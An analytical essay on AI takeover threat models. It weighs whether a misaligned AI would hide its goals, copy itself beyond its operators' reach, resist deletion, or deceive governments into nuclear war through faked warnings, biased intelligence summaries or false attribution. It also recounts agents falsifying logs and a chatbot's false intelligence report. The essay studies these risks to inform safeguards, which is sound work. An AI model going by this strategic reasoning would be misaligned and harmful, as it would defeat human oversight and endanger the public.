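Fearon shows that the advantage of surprise can rule out a peaceful bargain. Suppose that an AI and humans are dividing a pot of 100, and that a war would lose each side 10. The AI would win 60% of the time if it struck first but only 20% of the time if humans did. It could expect 60 − 10 from a surprise attack, so it would need a share of at least 50 to hold back. Humans could expect 80 − 10, so they would need at least 70. Those shares add up to 120, so no division of the pot would satisfy both sides. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back,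 but would rather live in peace than face a duel.

He doubts that states are ever in quite this position. He finds no sign that even the European leaders of July 1914, who had extreme ideas about the advantage of attacking first, thought this advantage made war inevitable. An AI and its operators could come much closer to it. The operators may be able to delete the AI in moments if they act first, but an AI that acts before them may be able to copy itself to computers they can't reach.

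An AI in that position also has a good reason not to negotiate. It would have to admit that it had goals of its own, and its makers would probably respond by retraining it or switching it off. It would be safer to seem helpful and keep those goals hidden. Open war therefore requires an AI that could survive discovery but could not win at once.

It is hard to say how long AI would stay in that middle range. If AI improves very quickly, it might pass from harmless to unbeatable before anyone had time to start a war. If progress is slow or uneven, an AI could have a real but uncertain chance of winning for years, and Goldstein's remedies would matter most during that period.

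### Could legal rights keep the peace?

An AI that expects to be deleted has nothing to lose by fighting, so threats of punishment won't deter it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) write that an AI is its maker's property under current law, and that a company has every reason to replace a model that shares 40% of the company's goals with one that shares 80%. They propose giving AIs some of the legal rights that corporations already have, so that AIs would have something to lose.

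They model this situation as a game in which each side can attack the other or ignore it. An attack by humans includes switching an AI off, retraining it or controlling it completely. The payoff numbers are illustrative, and the basic result depends only on their order.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AIs |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | AIs 1,000, humans 1,000 | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs ignore humans | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | AIs 3,000, humans 3,000 |

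Whatever humans do, the AIs get more by attacking. They get 1,000 instead of 0 if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. Humans face the same payoffs, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is called a prisoner's dilemma.

Giving AIs a right not to be deleted could remove their reason to fight, but Salib and Goldstein show that this arrangement is fragile. Humans could still make the AIs work all day, but an AI that obeyed would get, say, 1,500 instead of 0, and humans would keep 3,500. The AIs would prefer obeying to a war worth 1,000. However, if a successful surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans have to give up more than 1,000 to stop the AIs from rebelling, which leaves humans with less than 3,000. Humans would then do better to leave the AIs alone, and the AIs would do better to attack.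 The AIs would also have reason to doubt that humans would keep respecting a right that leaves them so much worse off.

Salib and Goldstein therefore prefer a right to make contracts, along with rights to own property and to sue for wrongs. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, because a breach might leave nobody to bring a suit and no court to hear it. But courts could enforce small bargains, such as an AI designing a vaccine in exchange for computing time to spend on its own goals. In their example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, compared with 1 if they don't trade.

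A successful attack gains 5,000 and each trade only 3, but trade can continue indefinitely unless an attack destroys the trading partner. If the two sides don't mind waiting, about 1,700 trades would be worth more than the attack, and Salib and Goldstein expect billions. AIs with property would also have something to lose, so fines could deter them from fraud or violence. Salib and Goldstein don't think AIs would need political rights for this, so their proposal is more modest than the citizenship that Goldstein suggests in his own paper.

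Fearon's example of the gunslingers raises a difficulty for this plan. Repeated dealings usually encourage cooperation because each side can punish the other next time, but a side killed by the first betrayal can't. Trade can still help if it makes each side more valuable to the other alive than dead, and each believes the other sees it that way. An AI that expected humans to attack anyway would still do better to attack first. Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were important trading partners.

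Humans would also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by spending her time operating. An AI might likewise leave less valuable work to people long after it became more capable than they are.

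Yudkowsky disputes this use of comparative advantage in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). The principle implies that two parties can gain from trade, but not that each gains more by trading than by killing the other and taking its property. It didn't protect horses from slaughter once there were cars. The objection is serious for a very capable AI, which could use the land and electricity that support a human worker to run more copies of itself. It matters less for an AI that still needs people to maintain its power supply. Salib and Goldstein accept that sufficiently powerful AIs might need nothing from humans, and their proposal is for AIs that could threaten humans but still need them.

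Giving AIs rights could also cause the kind of power shift that leads to war. An AI that can earn money and buy computers will become stronger, and humans who see this coming may want to stop it while they can. Salib and Goldstein think this danger is smaller than it looks, because the richer both sides become through trade, the more each would lose by fighting. That is plausible while the gains are fairly even, but if nearly all of them went to the AIs, humans would have less and less reason to protect the arrangement.

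Even a lasting peace might not leave humans in charge. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy and the state as AI replaces them, without any AI seizing power. AIs that owned property and worked without rest might eventually buy most important assets legally, which could leave humans with little say over their future.

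The game has only two players, "humans" and "AIs". Salib and Goldstein defend this simplification for AIs by arguing that millions of copies with identical goals might act as one. The simplification is harder to defend for humans, as they explain, because a company that shuts down a misaligned model keeps the benefit, while everybody shares the risk that the model will fight back. Even if humanity as a whole might prefer to trade with an AI, one company could still provoke it by trying to delete it.

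## Would a nuclear war help or harm the AI that caused it?

Nuclear war is an unusually wasteful method for an AI that has decided to use violence. It would kill many of the people who might switch the AI off, but also many of the people who keep it running, whether the AI fired the missiles itself or tricked a president into firing them.

### What the AI would lose

An AI model runs on chips in data centres, which need constant electricity and cooling. People refuel the power stations, repair the power lines and replace whatever breaks. They also have to replace the chips, which last about five to seven years according to AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The group argues that an AI that suddenly killed everybody in a world like today's would probably be killing itself.

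Chips would be the hardest for the AI to replace. The blogger dnhkng traces their supply chain in *The Silicon Leash*. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, which cost $20–40 billion each and take three to five years to build. Those factories depend on machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines, and it has more than 5,000 suppliers. A war could halt chip production without hitting any of the factories, because they would soon run out of parts, chemicals or staff.

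A nuclear explosion would wreck an ordinary data centre a few kilometres away. The world's largest cluster of data centres is in northern Virginia, roughly 50 kilometres from the Pentagon. It would probably survive the blast from a bomb on Washington but lose electricity.

Warheads can also damage electronics from space. When one explodes high above the atmosphere, its gamma rays knock electrons out of air molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which produces an electromagnetic pulse that can burn out circuits hundreds of kilometres away. A slower disturbance then drives currents through long power lines. These currents can overheat the large transformers a grid relies on. In July 1962, an American test 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away. Experts disagree about how badly this would affect a modern grid. In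 a 2019 study, the American electricity industry's research institute expected regional blackouts, while a commission set up by Congress had warned that large areas could lose power for months or longer.

The damage to the AI would depend on who was fighting. A nuclear war between India and Pakistan would leave American data centres and Taiwanese chip factories standing. A war between the United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, would threaten both, along with Chinese data centres. A distant war would therefore do the least damage to an AI in Virginia, but it would also do the least harm to the people who could switch that AI off.

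### Why self-sufficiency matters most

Damage alone might not deter a patient AI. If its goals would take centuries to achieve, it might accept losing nine-tenths of its computers for a few decades to get a better chance of lasting control. The greater danger to the AI is that its last chips would fail before it could make new ones.

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI has a 50% chance of gaining control without a war. A nuclear war would weaken humans so much that the AI's chance would rise to 80%, provided it could keep itself running afterwards. If it has a 50% chance of keeping itself running, the war gives it a 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% chance of control, so it does better to avoid one. If it has a 90% chance of keeping itself running, the war gives it a 72% chance of control, so it does better to start one. Whether a war helps an AI could therefore depend on whether it still needs human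 workers.

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risk of AI takeover, proposed counting AIs as self-sufficient if they and their machines could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human died. Robots would have to maintain the power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build somewhere to house them. Cotra says AIs clearly can't do this now. She thinks they might be able to within five years, and more likely than not within ten.

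The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes about AI and robotics, thinks there is less than a 10% chance that AI will stop needing humans within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Cotra believes companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but accepts that these aren't very useful yet. She thinks the main obstacle is the software that controls them, which is improving quickly. Lee thinks the bodies aren't good enough either. Robots still struggle to pick things up without crushing them, and a robot that goes back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor can't replace a worker whose body lasts for decades. He also points to Starship's small delivery robots, which seemed ready to spread everywhere when he saw them six years earlier but still haven't.

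Lee also argues that chipmaking depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. He thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of technicians know which settings stop a particular machine from going wrong. Cotra replies that companies will train AIs to do those jobs because automation is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

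The delivery robots are better evidence about businesses than about an AI after a war, because they had to make a profit. An AI with no competitors could put up with slow robots that used a lot of resources. But it would also have to repair them in a ruined economy with few spare parts.

Cotra and Lee disagree less about the present. Cotra guesses that AI systems currently need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee doesn't dispute this. Cotra would like to see a detailed count, which nobody has done, and to track how the number falls, because an AI that needed only a few hundred or thousand people could perhaps coerce or recruit them. Even if her guess is ten times too high, an AI that caused a global nuclear war today would need millions of people to keep working afterwards.

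An AI might not need to make chips straight away. With most homes and factories no longer using electricity, a few surviving power stations could supply a few surviving data centres, and the existing chips would last for years. The AI would need only to be confident that it could build the rest of its industry before they failed. AI Impacts answers that the AI would be risking its future on untested skills, and that humans would notice it practising chip manufacture much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. This is a good point about an AI working in secret, but it is less reassuring if Cotra is right that chipmakers and AI companies will race to automate their own factories, because the companies would then do the testing for the AI.

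### RAND's extinction study

RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on Cold War nuclear strategy, published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* in May 2025. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They assumed the AI intended to cause human extinction and asked only whether it could succeed. The collapse of civilisation didn't count as extinction, because some people would survive.

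A RAND study examined nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate heating of the planet. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes it at length, the study considered three ways AI might lead to nuclear use. A government could include AI in the decision-making chain, an AI could deceive the people in that chain, or it could take control of the weapons without permission. The deception could be "soft", such as messages that convince leaders that a strike is necessary, or "hard", such as false technical data.

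The team found no plausible way for a nuclear war to cause human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, the explosions wouldn't reach everyone, because people are too numerous and too spread out. Vermeer writes that the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and that there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.

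The team was more worried about the other two methods, disease and industrial gases. They couldn't rule out that a combination of diseases, followed by attacks on isolated survivors, would cause extinction, although a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. A few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial gases, which trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, could make the planet uninhabitable.

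Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to finish the job:

- the goal of causing human extinction
- control of the physical systems involved, such as missiles or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

The last of these is self-sufficiency. The first is debatable, since an AI might kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing another goal. RAND argues that none of its three methods would kill everyone by accident, because each needs long, deliberate follow-up. That argument seems right for nuclear war.

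Nuclear weapons could still contribute to an extinction that they couldn't cause alone. The study notes that a disease might not need to kill more than 99% of people if an AI also fired nuclear weapons at the places where survivors gathered.

### How many people would survive

Most estimates of deaths from a large nuclear war depend on nuclear winter. Burning cities would send soot into the upper atmosphere, where it could block sunlight for years and ruin harvests, even in countries far from the fighting. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, cites estimates by Lili Xia and colleagues that over 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and over 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Jon Reisner and colleagues predict that much less soot would form and spread, with less severe results. According to the review, a nuclear war would be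 unlikely to cause extinction directly.

In 2021, Congress asked the US National Academies to study the environmental effects of nuclear war (Ross 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). The resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), finds the greatest uncertainty in how cities would burn, how much smoke they would give off, and how people would respond to food shortages. Governments could save a great many lives by sharing food and switching to crops that tolerate the cold, but hoarding food would make the famine worse.

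RAND's finding is compatible with even the highest of these figures. If 5 billion people died, about 3 billion would remain, far too many for an AI that wanted humans out of the way. An AI that still needed tens of millions of workers would have enough survivors, but starving people would have little reason to keep supplying lithography parts to the Netherlands or chips to a data centre. If Reisner's team is right about the soot, the AI would keep more of its workforce but also face more functioning governments and armies.

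### Control without extinction

Critics of the RAND study replied that it had addressed the wrong question, because people who seize power rarely do so by killing all their subjects. In May 1940, German bombers killed roughly a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Netherlands, a country of about 9 million, surrendered within about a day. An AI that had gained lasting control could take its time with anything else it wanted to do to humans, including killing them.

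This is the critics' best point, because control requires much less killing than extinction. Evidence that extinction is hard therefore doesn't show that a takeover is hard. An AI could also take over before it was self-sufficient. Cotra considers it plausible that AIs could hold firm control of the world while people still did essential physical work for them. But the Dutch example leaves out how an occupier stays in charge. Germany had an army in the country that had been winning for four days when the bombs fell, and it threatened to bomb more cities. An AI would also need a way to make people obey after the first shock, using its own machines or human helpers.

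The critics also pointed out that the study treats deception of nuclear decision-makers and unauthorised control of the weapons as serious risks, and rules out extinction by these routes only because a single nuclear winter probably wouldn't kill everyone. They are right. A war that killed 5 billion people would not count as extinction in RAND's test, so anyone who wants to prevent a nuclear war should still find the study alarming.

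They also objected that a superintelligence wouldn't have to limit itself to the three methods RAND chose. That's true, and the study can't establish that humans would survive every possible attack. But an argument based on methods nobody has thought of can't be tested. It also doesn't affect the finding about nuclear weapons, whose effects physicists understand much better than those of weapons nobody has invented. If an AI did have a better method, it would have even less use for a nuclear war.

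### What the AI might gain

An AI that was about to lose everything anyway might be willing to start a nuclear war. Skynet is in that position in *Terminator 2*, but its attack works only because it already controls the missiles. An AI without that access would need time to deceive two governments, and its operators could cut the power long before it succeeded. The war might also destroy the computers the AI was trying to save. Copying itself elsewhere would be quicker and safer, and once it had done so, it would no longer need the war. It might still want to distract the people searching for the copy, but a nuclear alert that didn't lead to war would do that without destroying the power grid.

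An AI might also want to cripple a rival AI in another country that was about to overtake it. A nuclear war could destroy that country's data centres, but the retaliation would probably destroy the first AI's own. Sabotage would do the AI much less harm. So would a conventional attack on the few factories that make advanced chips, though that would cut off both sides' supply for years. An AI that already had more computers could benefit from the shortage, because its rival couldn't catch up by buying more.

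War could also stop humans from cooperating. Two governments at war would be much less likely to warn each other about a strange program, even if they had a channel for AI incidents. Each would also be reluctant to switch off an AI that was helping it to fight. But intense rivalry without war could produce much the same distrust, as it does in *AI 2027*, and a nuclear war might even make shutdown easier by blacking out the data centres. Unlike rivalry, though, a nuclear war would destroy armed forces that might otherwise bomb the AI's bases, which is why the AI in Clymer's scenario hopes for one.

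The AI could instead threaten a nuclear war without starting one, as Colossus does for most of its film. If people gave in, the AI would gain power and keep the grid, the factories and the workers. But it would have to reveal itself, and it would need weapons that humans couldn't quickly disconnect. People might also doubt that an AI would carry out a threat that would destroy its own power supply. One way around this problem, which Schelling described, is to threaten a growing risk of disaster instead of a certain one. An AI could disrupt warning systems during a crisis and refuse to stop until it got concessions. That threat is easier to believe because the AI wouldn't have to choose war, though the disruption might still cause one.

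| Option | What the AI might gain | What it would put at risk | When it might make sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Weaker armies and governments, a ruined rival | Its power, chips and workers | It can rebuild alone, or will lose everything otherwise |
| Conventional war | Distracted governments that want more military AI | Chip supplies, and escalation to nuclear war | A rival is catching up and sabotage has failed |
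| Threat of nuclear war | Concessions with little damage | Its secrecy, and an accidental war | It controls weapons that humans can't disconnect |
| No war | More computers, robots and trust | Replacement or discovery while it waits | It can wait without arousing suspicion |

A conventional war would serve several of these purposes with less damage, and most of the power grid would survive. Governments at war pay for factories, drones and software that they would debate for years in peacetime. But a war over Taiwan would endanger the factories that make most of the world's advanced chips, and the AI couldn't be sure that a limited war would stay limited.

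Peace looks better than either kind of war for an AI that can wait. Companies and governments are already paying for the robots and automated factories it would need. Cotra describes a later stage, well beyond bare self-sufficiency, when every country relies on a fully automated military. She thinks AIs could then take over easily if they wanted to. An AI that expected to reach that stage with its goals intact would have little reason to risk a nuclear war before then.

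But the AI might not expect to last that long, since its makers could retrain or replace it within months. It could also misjudge how well it would manage without people, particularly if no chip factory had ever run without them. AI Impacts notes that its argument applies only to an AI that cares about the long term. If a war served a short-term goal, the failure of the AI's chips a few years later wouldn't deter it.

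## How could an AI draw nuclear powers into war with each other?

An AI that wanted a nuclear war but controlled no missiles would have to get governments to fire theirs. Strategists studied much the same problem around 1960, with a hostile or desperate country in place of the AI.

Herman Kahn, then at RAND, wrote about such "catalytic" wars in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). In one of his examples, India is losing a war with China and decides that its best hope is to get the United States to attack China and Russia. Two years later, Donald Kobe tried to treat the idea more formally in *A Theory of Catalytic War*.

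South Africa later planned something similar on a smaller scale. It secretly built six nuclear bombs. If Soviet-backed forces threatened to overrun the country, it intended to reveal the bombs privately to Western governments and then, if necessary, test one. It hoped the United States would step in to stop the crisis from getting worse. South Africa never had to try this, and it dismantled the bombs around 1990.

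Many strategists thought a full catalytic war was unworkable. In 1960 a third country would probably have needed its own nuclear weapon and a way to make its attack look like a superpower's, and it would have risked destruction if discovered. In *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, the political scientist James Johnson (2021) argues that technology is removing some of these obstacles. He thinks a terrorist group or a third state may soon find it easier to provoke two nuclear powers into war than to get a nuclear weapon or a dirty bomb, especially if the leaders involved aren't thinking rationally. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), a review of his later book, he also doubts that deterrence based on rational choice can cope with misinformation and manipulation.

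Johnson is writing about people who use AI as a tool. A misaligned AI acting for itself would have an advantage over Kahn's India, because it has no cities that a superpower could bomb in retaliation. It might also already be operating inside both governments' computers. But it would probably depend on the power grids of the countries it was trying to ruin.

### What would have to go wrong

In 2016 the website AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened to attack Pakistan with nuclear weapons if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, warned Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry soon denied the story. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomy and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, Johnson's summary of his own article, opens with this incident.

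A crude fake fooled a minister in a nuclear-armed state, but it came nowhere near starting a war. Israel and Pakistan weren't in a crisis, so neither had forces on alert. Only Pakistan was misled, and Israel had plenty of time to correct the mistake in public. An AI trying to start a war would probably need a crisis already under way, a falsehood that each side believed, and too little time or contact for anyone to correct it.

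A crisis makes people more likely to believe the same evidence of an attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a surprise attack is one in a million on an ordinary day and one in a hundred on the worst day of a crisis. A warning system almost never misses an attack, but it gives a false alarm on one day in a thousand. On an ordinary day, an alarm would mean only a 0.1% chance of a real attack, because false alarms are far more common than attacks. On the worst day of the crisis, the same alarm would mean a 91% chance. An AI that could choose its moment would therefore need much weaker evidence to convince people that an attack was under way than one that had to act in peacetime.

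The AI might need to deceive only one side. If one government believes a false report and puts its forces on alert, the other will detect a real alert and may respond with its own, as happens in Clymer's scenario.

Faster computers could reduce the time available for correcting a mistake. Governments around the Taiwan Strait, the South China Sea and the Korean Peninsula are already under pressure to detect military activity quickly and decide whether to react. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, warns that faster warning may leave less time to interpret events, consult others and reconsider. Earlier warning should give leaders more time to check whether it is correct, but they may instead feel they have to respond sooner.

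### False evidence

The most obvious way to plant a false belief is to fake evidence, such as an intercepted message, a video or the data on a warning screen. The fake works only if independent evidence doesn't contradict it. Missile warnings from satellites can be checked against radar, and three Cold War false alarms show how well this works.

On 9 November 1979, a test scenario set off a false alarm at NORAD that lasted about six minutes. By the time officers had used satellite and radar data to rule out an attack, fighters had taken off and the president's airborne command post had left without him.

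On 3 June 1980, screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and then many more. Bomber crews started their engines. But the number of missiles kept changing, different command centres had different figures, and the sensors had detected nothing. Engineers traced the fault to a 46-cent computer chip, which had been putting 2s in place of 0s in the count of incoming missiles.

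During one of these alarms, an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to tell him that 250 Soviet missiles were coming. In a second call, the number rose to 2,200. Brzezinski didn't wake his wife, because he thought everyone would soon be dead. He was about to telephone Carter when he learned in a third call that no other warning system had detected a launch. Robert Gates, later the director of the CIA, tells the story in his memoir *From the Shadows* (1996).

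The outcome of the Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 depended much more on one man. US-Soviet relations were very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. At a bunker south of Moscow, a new satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. Ground radars could not have detected real missiles for several minutes, so the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had no independent evidence. He reported a false alarm. He later said that he didn't fully trust the new system and had expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, but that he had never been sure.

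The satellites had misidentified sunlight on high clouds as rocket flames. For those few minutes, the check on the false alarm was Petrov's judgment of whether to trust the system. Some specialists doubt that Soviet leaders would have launched on a satellite warning alone, so he may not have saved the world single-handedly.

All three alarms were accidents, and accidental alarms often look implausible. In 1980 the number of missiles on the displays kept changing, and in 1983 an attack with five missiles made little military sense. An AI that wanted officers to believe in an attack would show them a plausible one. The 1979 alarm is therefore the best guide to a deliberate fake. It came from a test scenario whose writers had tried to make it realistic, and officers could tell it was false only by checking other instruments.

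In the invented example above, suppose that radar would miss a real attack one time in a hundred. If the radar detects nothing, the chance that the attack is real falls from 91% to about 9%. That is still frightening, but it gives a president a good reason to wait. The radar check works only if the radar and the satellite can't both be wrong for the same reason. An AI that had corrupted both would leave officers almost certain of an attack that wasn't happening.

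For missile warning this is a strong check, because an AI would have to deceive different instruments, run by different crews, at the same moment. But documents and recordings can't be checked against radar. In October 2002 the American embassy in Rome received papers about a supposed sale of uranium from Niger to Iraq. One letter carried the signature of a minister who had left office more than ten years before its date. The UN's nuclear inspectors obtained the papers in February 2003, the month before the United States invaded Iraq, and recognised them as forgeries within hours. By then George W. Bush had told Congress, citing British intelligence, that Iraq had sought uranium from Africa. British intelligence maintained that it had other evidence.

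### Biased advice

An AI could also influence how people interpret evidence without altering it. Intelligence agencies collect far more than anyone can read, so analysts increasingly ask AI to summarise it. An AI trying to start a war could leave out reassuring reports and describe ambiguous ones as threatening, and it might do so without writing a false sentence.

False reports have helped draw countries into war without AI. In August 1964 American destroyers reported a North Vietnamese attack that never took place, and Congress soon authorised the use of force. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, later found that the agency had left out nearly 90% of the relevant intercepts when it reported on that night. Anyone who had read them all could have seen that there was no attack.

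Checking for biased advice requires somebody to read the original material, preferably somebody inclined to disagree. This check is much weaker than the check on a missile warning, because biased advice may contain nothing that looks false, and because people turned to AI in the first place to avoid reading everything. Asking a second AI to check the summary would help only if it didn't share the first one's bias, and a second copy of the same model probably would share it.

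People may also trust an AI's advice too much. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI. Participants who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, while those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much. The most knowledgeable were less prone to either. The participants were members of the public with little at stake, so the study can't show how professional analysts would behave in a crisis, but it suggests that a short training course could increase overreliance.

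Biased advice works slowly. Over several months, it could persuade a government that its rival was planning an attack, but it wouldn't give that government a reason to fire missiles on a particular night. It would be more dangerous if a false alarm followed, because an official who already expects an attack will demand less proof.

### Provocation blamed on another state

An AI might instead do something hostile itself, such as attack a country's computer networks, and make it look like the work of a rival government. The damage would be real, so to uncover the deception the country would have to find out who caused it, which is called attribution, rather than just confirm that it had happened.

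In February 2018 hackers disrupted the computers of the Winter Olympics in South Korea on the night of the opening ceremony. Their software contained traces of tools associated with North Korea. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky found that somebody had forged one of those traces to mislead investigators. Within about two weeks American officials privately blamed Russian military intelligence, and in October 2020 the United States charged six of the agency's officers with this and other attacks.

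Investigators correctly identified the attackers in that case, but it took weeks. They had that much time because no government was going to launch missiles over a disrupted sporting event. During a nuclear crisis, a government might feel it had only hours. A superintelligent AI might also leave fewer clues than the Russian hackers did.

AI systems have already tried to hide what they were doing. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to conceal their activity by falsifying logs. Framing someone else convincingly is harder than covering one's own tracks, since investigators will compare the clues with everything they know about the suspect. But a framed government would struggle to defend itself, because its rival would expect it to deny the attack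 whether or not it was guilty.

The strength of this check depends mainly on whether leaders are willing to wait. A cyberattack on a power company doesn't threaten a country's ability to retaliate, so a president loses little by letting the investigation finish. An attack that appeared to disable nuclear command systems would put a president under far more pressure to respond before anyone knew who had done it.

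### The Chinese ship

The known case closest to a military clash caused by false AI intelligence became public on 18 September 2026, when CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The article describes events that spring, during the American war with Iran.

US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, had intelligence about the cargo list of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. An analyst in Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated across the military.

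Commanders believed the report and prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were getting ready to board, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the intelligence more closely and discovered that it had come from a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

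All of this comes from people who spoke to CNN anonymously. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* gives the number of sources for each main claim.

| Claim | Who told CNN |
|---|---|
| The military moved to intercept the ship | Four unnamed sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two unnamed sources |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | Two unnamed sources |
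| Similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies | One unnamed source |

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's questions. CNN couldn't find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* also lists as unknown what checks the report passed before it reached the boarding force, and whether the analyst realised that the chatbot had added its own interpretation. Four sources make it likely that something like this happened, but the details could change if the military ever publishes an account.

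The claim that the report "almost started a war" is weaker because it is one person's opinion of what China would have done. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* attributes the claim to the same person who called the report "entirely false", while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes the two remarks to different people.

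A similar incident in 1993 ended without fighting. American intelligence was sure that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, until China agreed to an inspection in a Saudi port. Inspectors found no such chemicals. China was furious, and the United States refused to apologise. An armed boarding during another war would have made diplomacy harder, but even a violent one might well have ended in protests and sanctions.

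This was an AI error, and there is no evidence that the chatbot was trying to deceive anybody or had any goal a war would have served. But a hostile AI could spread a false claim the same way. Once the analyst had put the chatbot's guess into the usual format, it looked like any other intelligence report, and officers had no obvious reason to treat it differently.

Officials caught the error late, and nobody has explained what prompted the check. The mistake was also fairly easy to catch, since it was a guess about cargo that did not hold up when officials looked at it closely. An AI that wanted the ship boarded could have prepared for that second look by making the supporting evidence match the guess.

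The conditions that led to the mistake are still common. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models. More than 1.3 million had used the Pentagon's own AI service within five months, according to TechRadar. American officials told CNN that there is no single standard for verifying the output of these tools, and several sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust them without checking them enough (Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*). Some intelligence officials also complained that AI had increased the pressure to produce reports quickly.

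### Would a president believe it?

Singer, writing three months before CNN's story, thought that AI would not start a nuclear war because political leaders have too much confidence in their own judgement to hand over the decision or blindly follow a machine's advice. He points out that no president would let an AI choose a Supreme Court justice, let alone decide on a nuclear strike, and that only 3% of Americans think we should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Dictators are even less willing to share such decisions. An AI adviser would also have to withstand enemies' attempts to manipulate its inputs, and it would have no examples of nuclear wars to learn from.

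He even thinks a leader is very unlikely to consult an AI about a nuclear strike. A commenter on the essay disagrees, asking whether a president would really ignore the best political and military adviser in history, "Not even as one advisor among many?" The commenter is probably right. Officials already use chatbots for intelligence work, and a president could listen to an AI without feeling any less in charge.

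A better reply is that an AI can mislead a president who never consults one. The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship thought they were acting on an analyst's report. A president who would never trust a chatbot may trust a general, who trusts an analyst, who has trusted a chatbot. Good judgement doesn't protect against this, because a president who reasons well from false information can still go to war.

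Singer accepts much of this. He writes that fake images and videos have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers, and that American and Pakistani leaders have reacted to AI-generated images and posted them online. He adds that leaders under pressure tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis, officials proposed many of the most dangerous options in the early days, and had time to discard them. He concludes that AI misleads humans and so makes them more likely to start a war. He doesn't consider that an AI might mislead them for its own purposes.

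His point about leaders still has some merit. A leader who wants to avoid a nuclear war will look for reasons to doubt the evidence for starting one, and will probably demand far more proof than an officer deciding whether to board a cargo ship. There have been several false warnings of nuclear attack, and no leader has ever ordered a nuclear strike because of one. The experiments on persuasion bear on how far current AI systems can wear down that kind of resistance.

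### Which safeguards would help?

The Chinese ship incident is a good case for tracing intelligence to its origin. Readers of a report should be able to see which original document or intercept supports each claim, and whether a person or an AI interpreted it. If the report on the ship had been marked to show that a chatbot identified the cargo, somebody might have checked before the aircraft took off. Labels alone won't be enough if AI helps produce nearly every report, because readers will stop noticing them.

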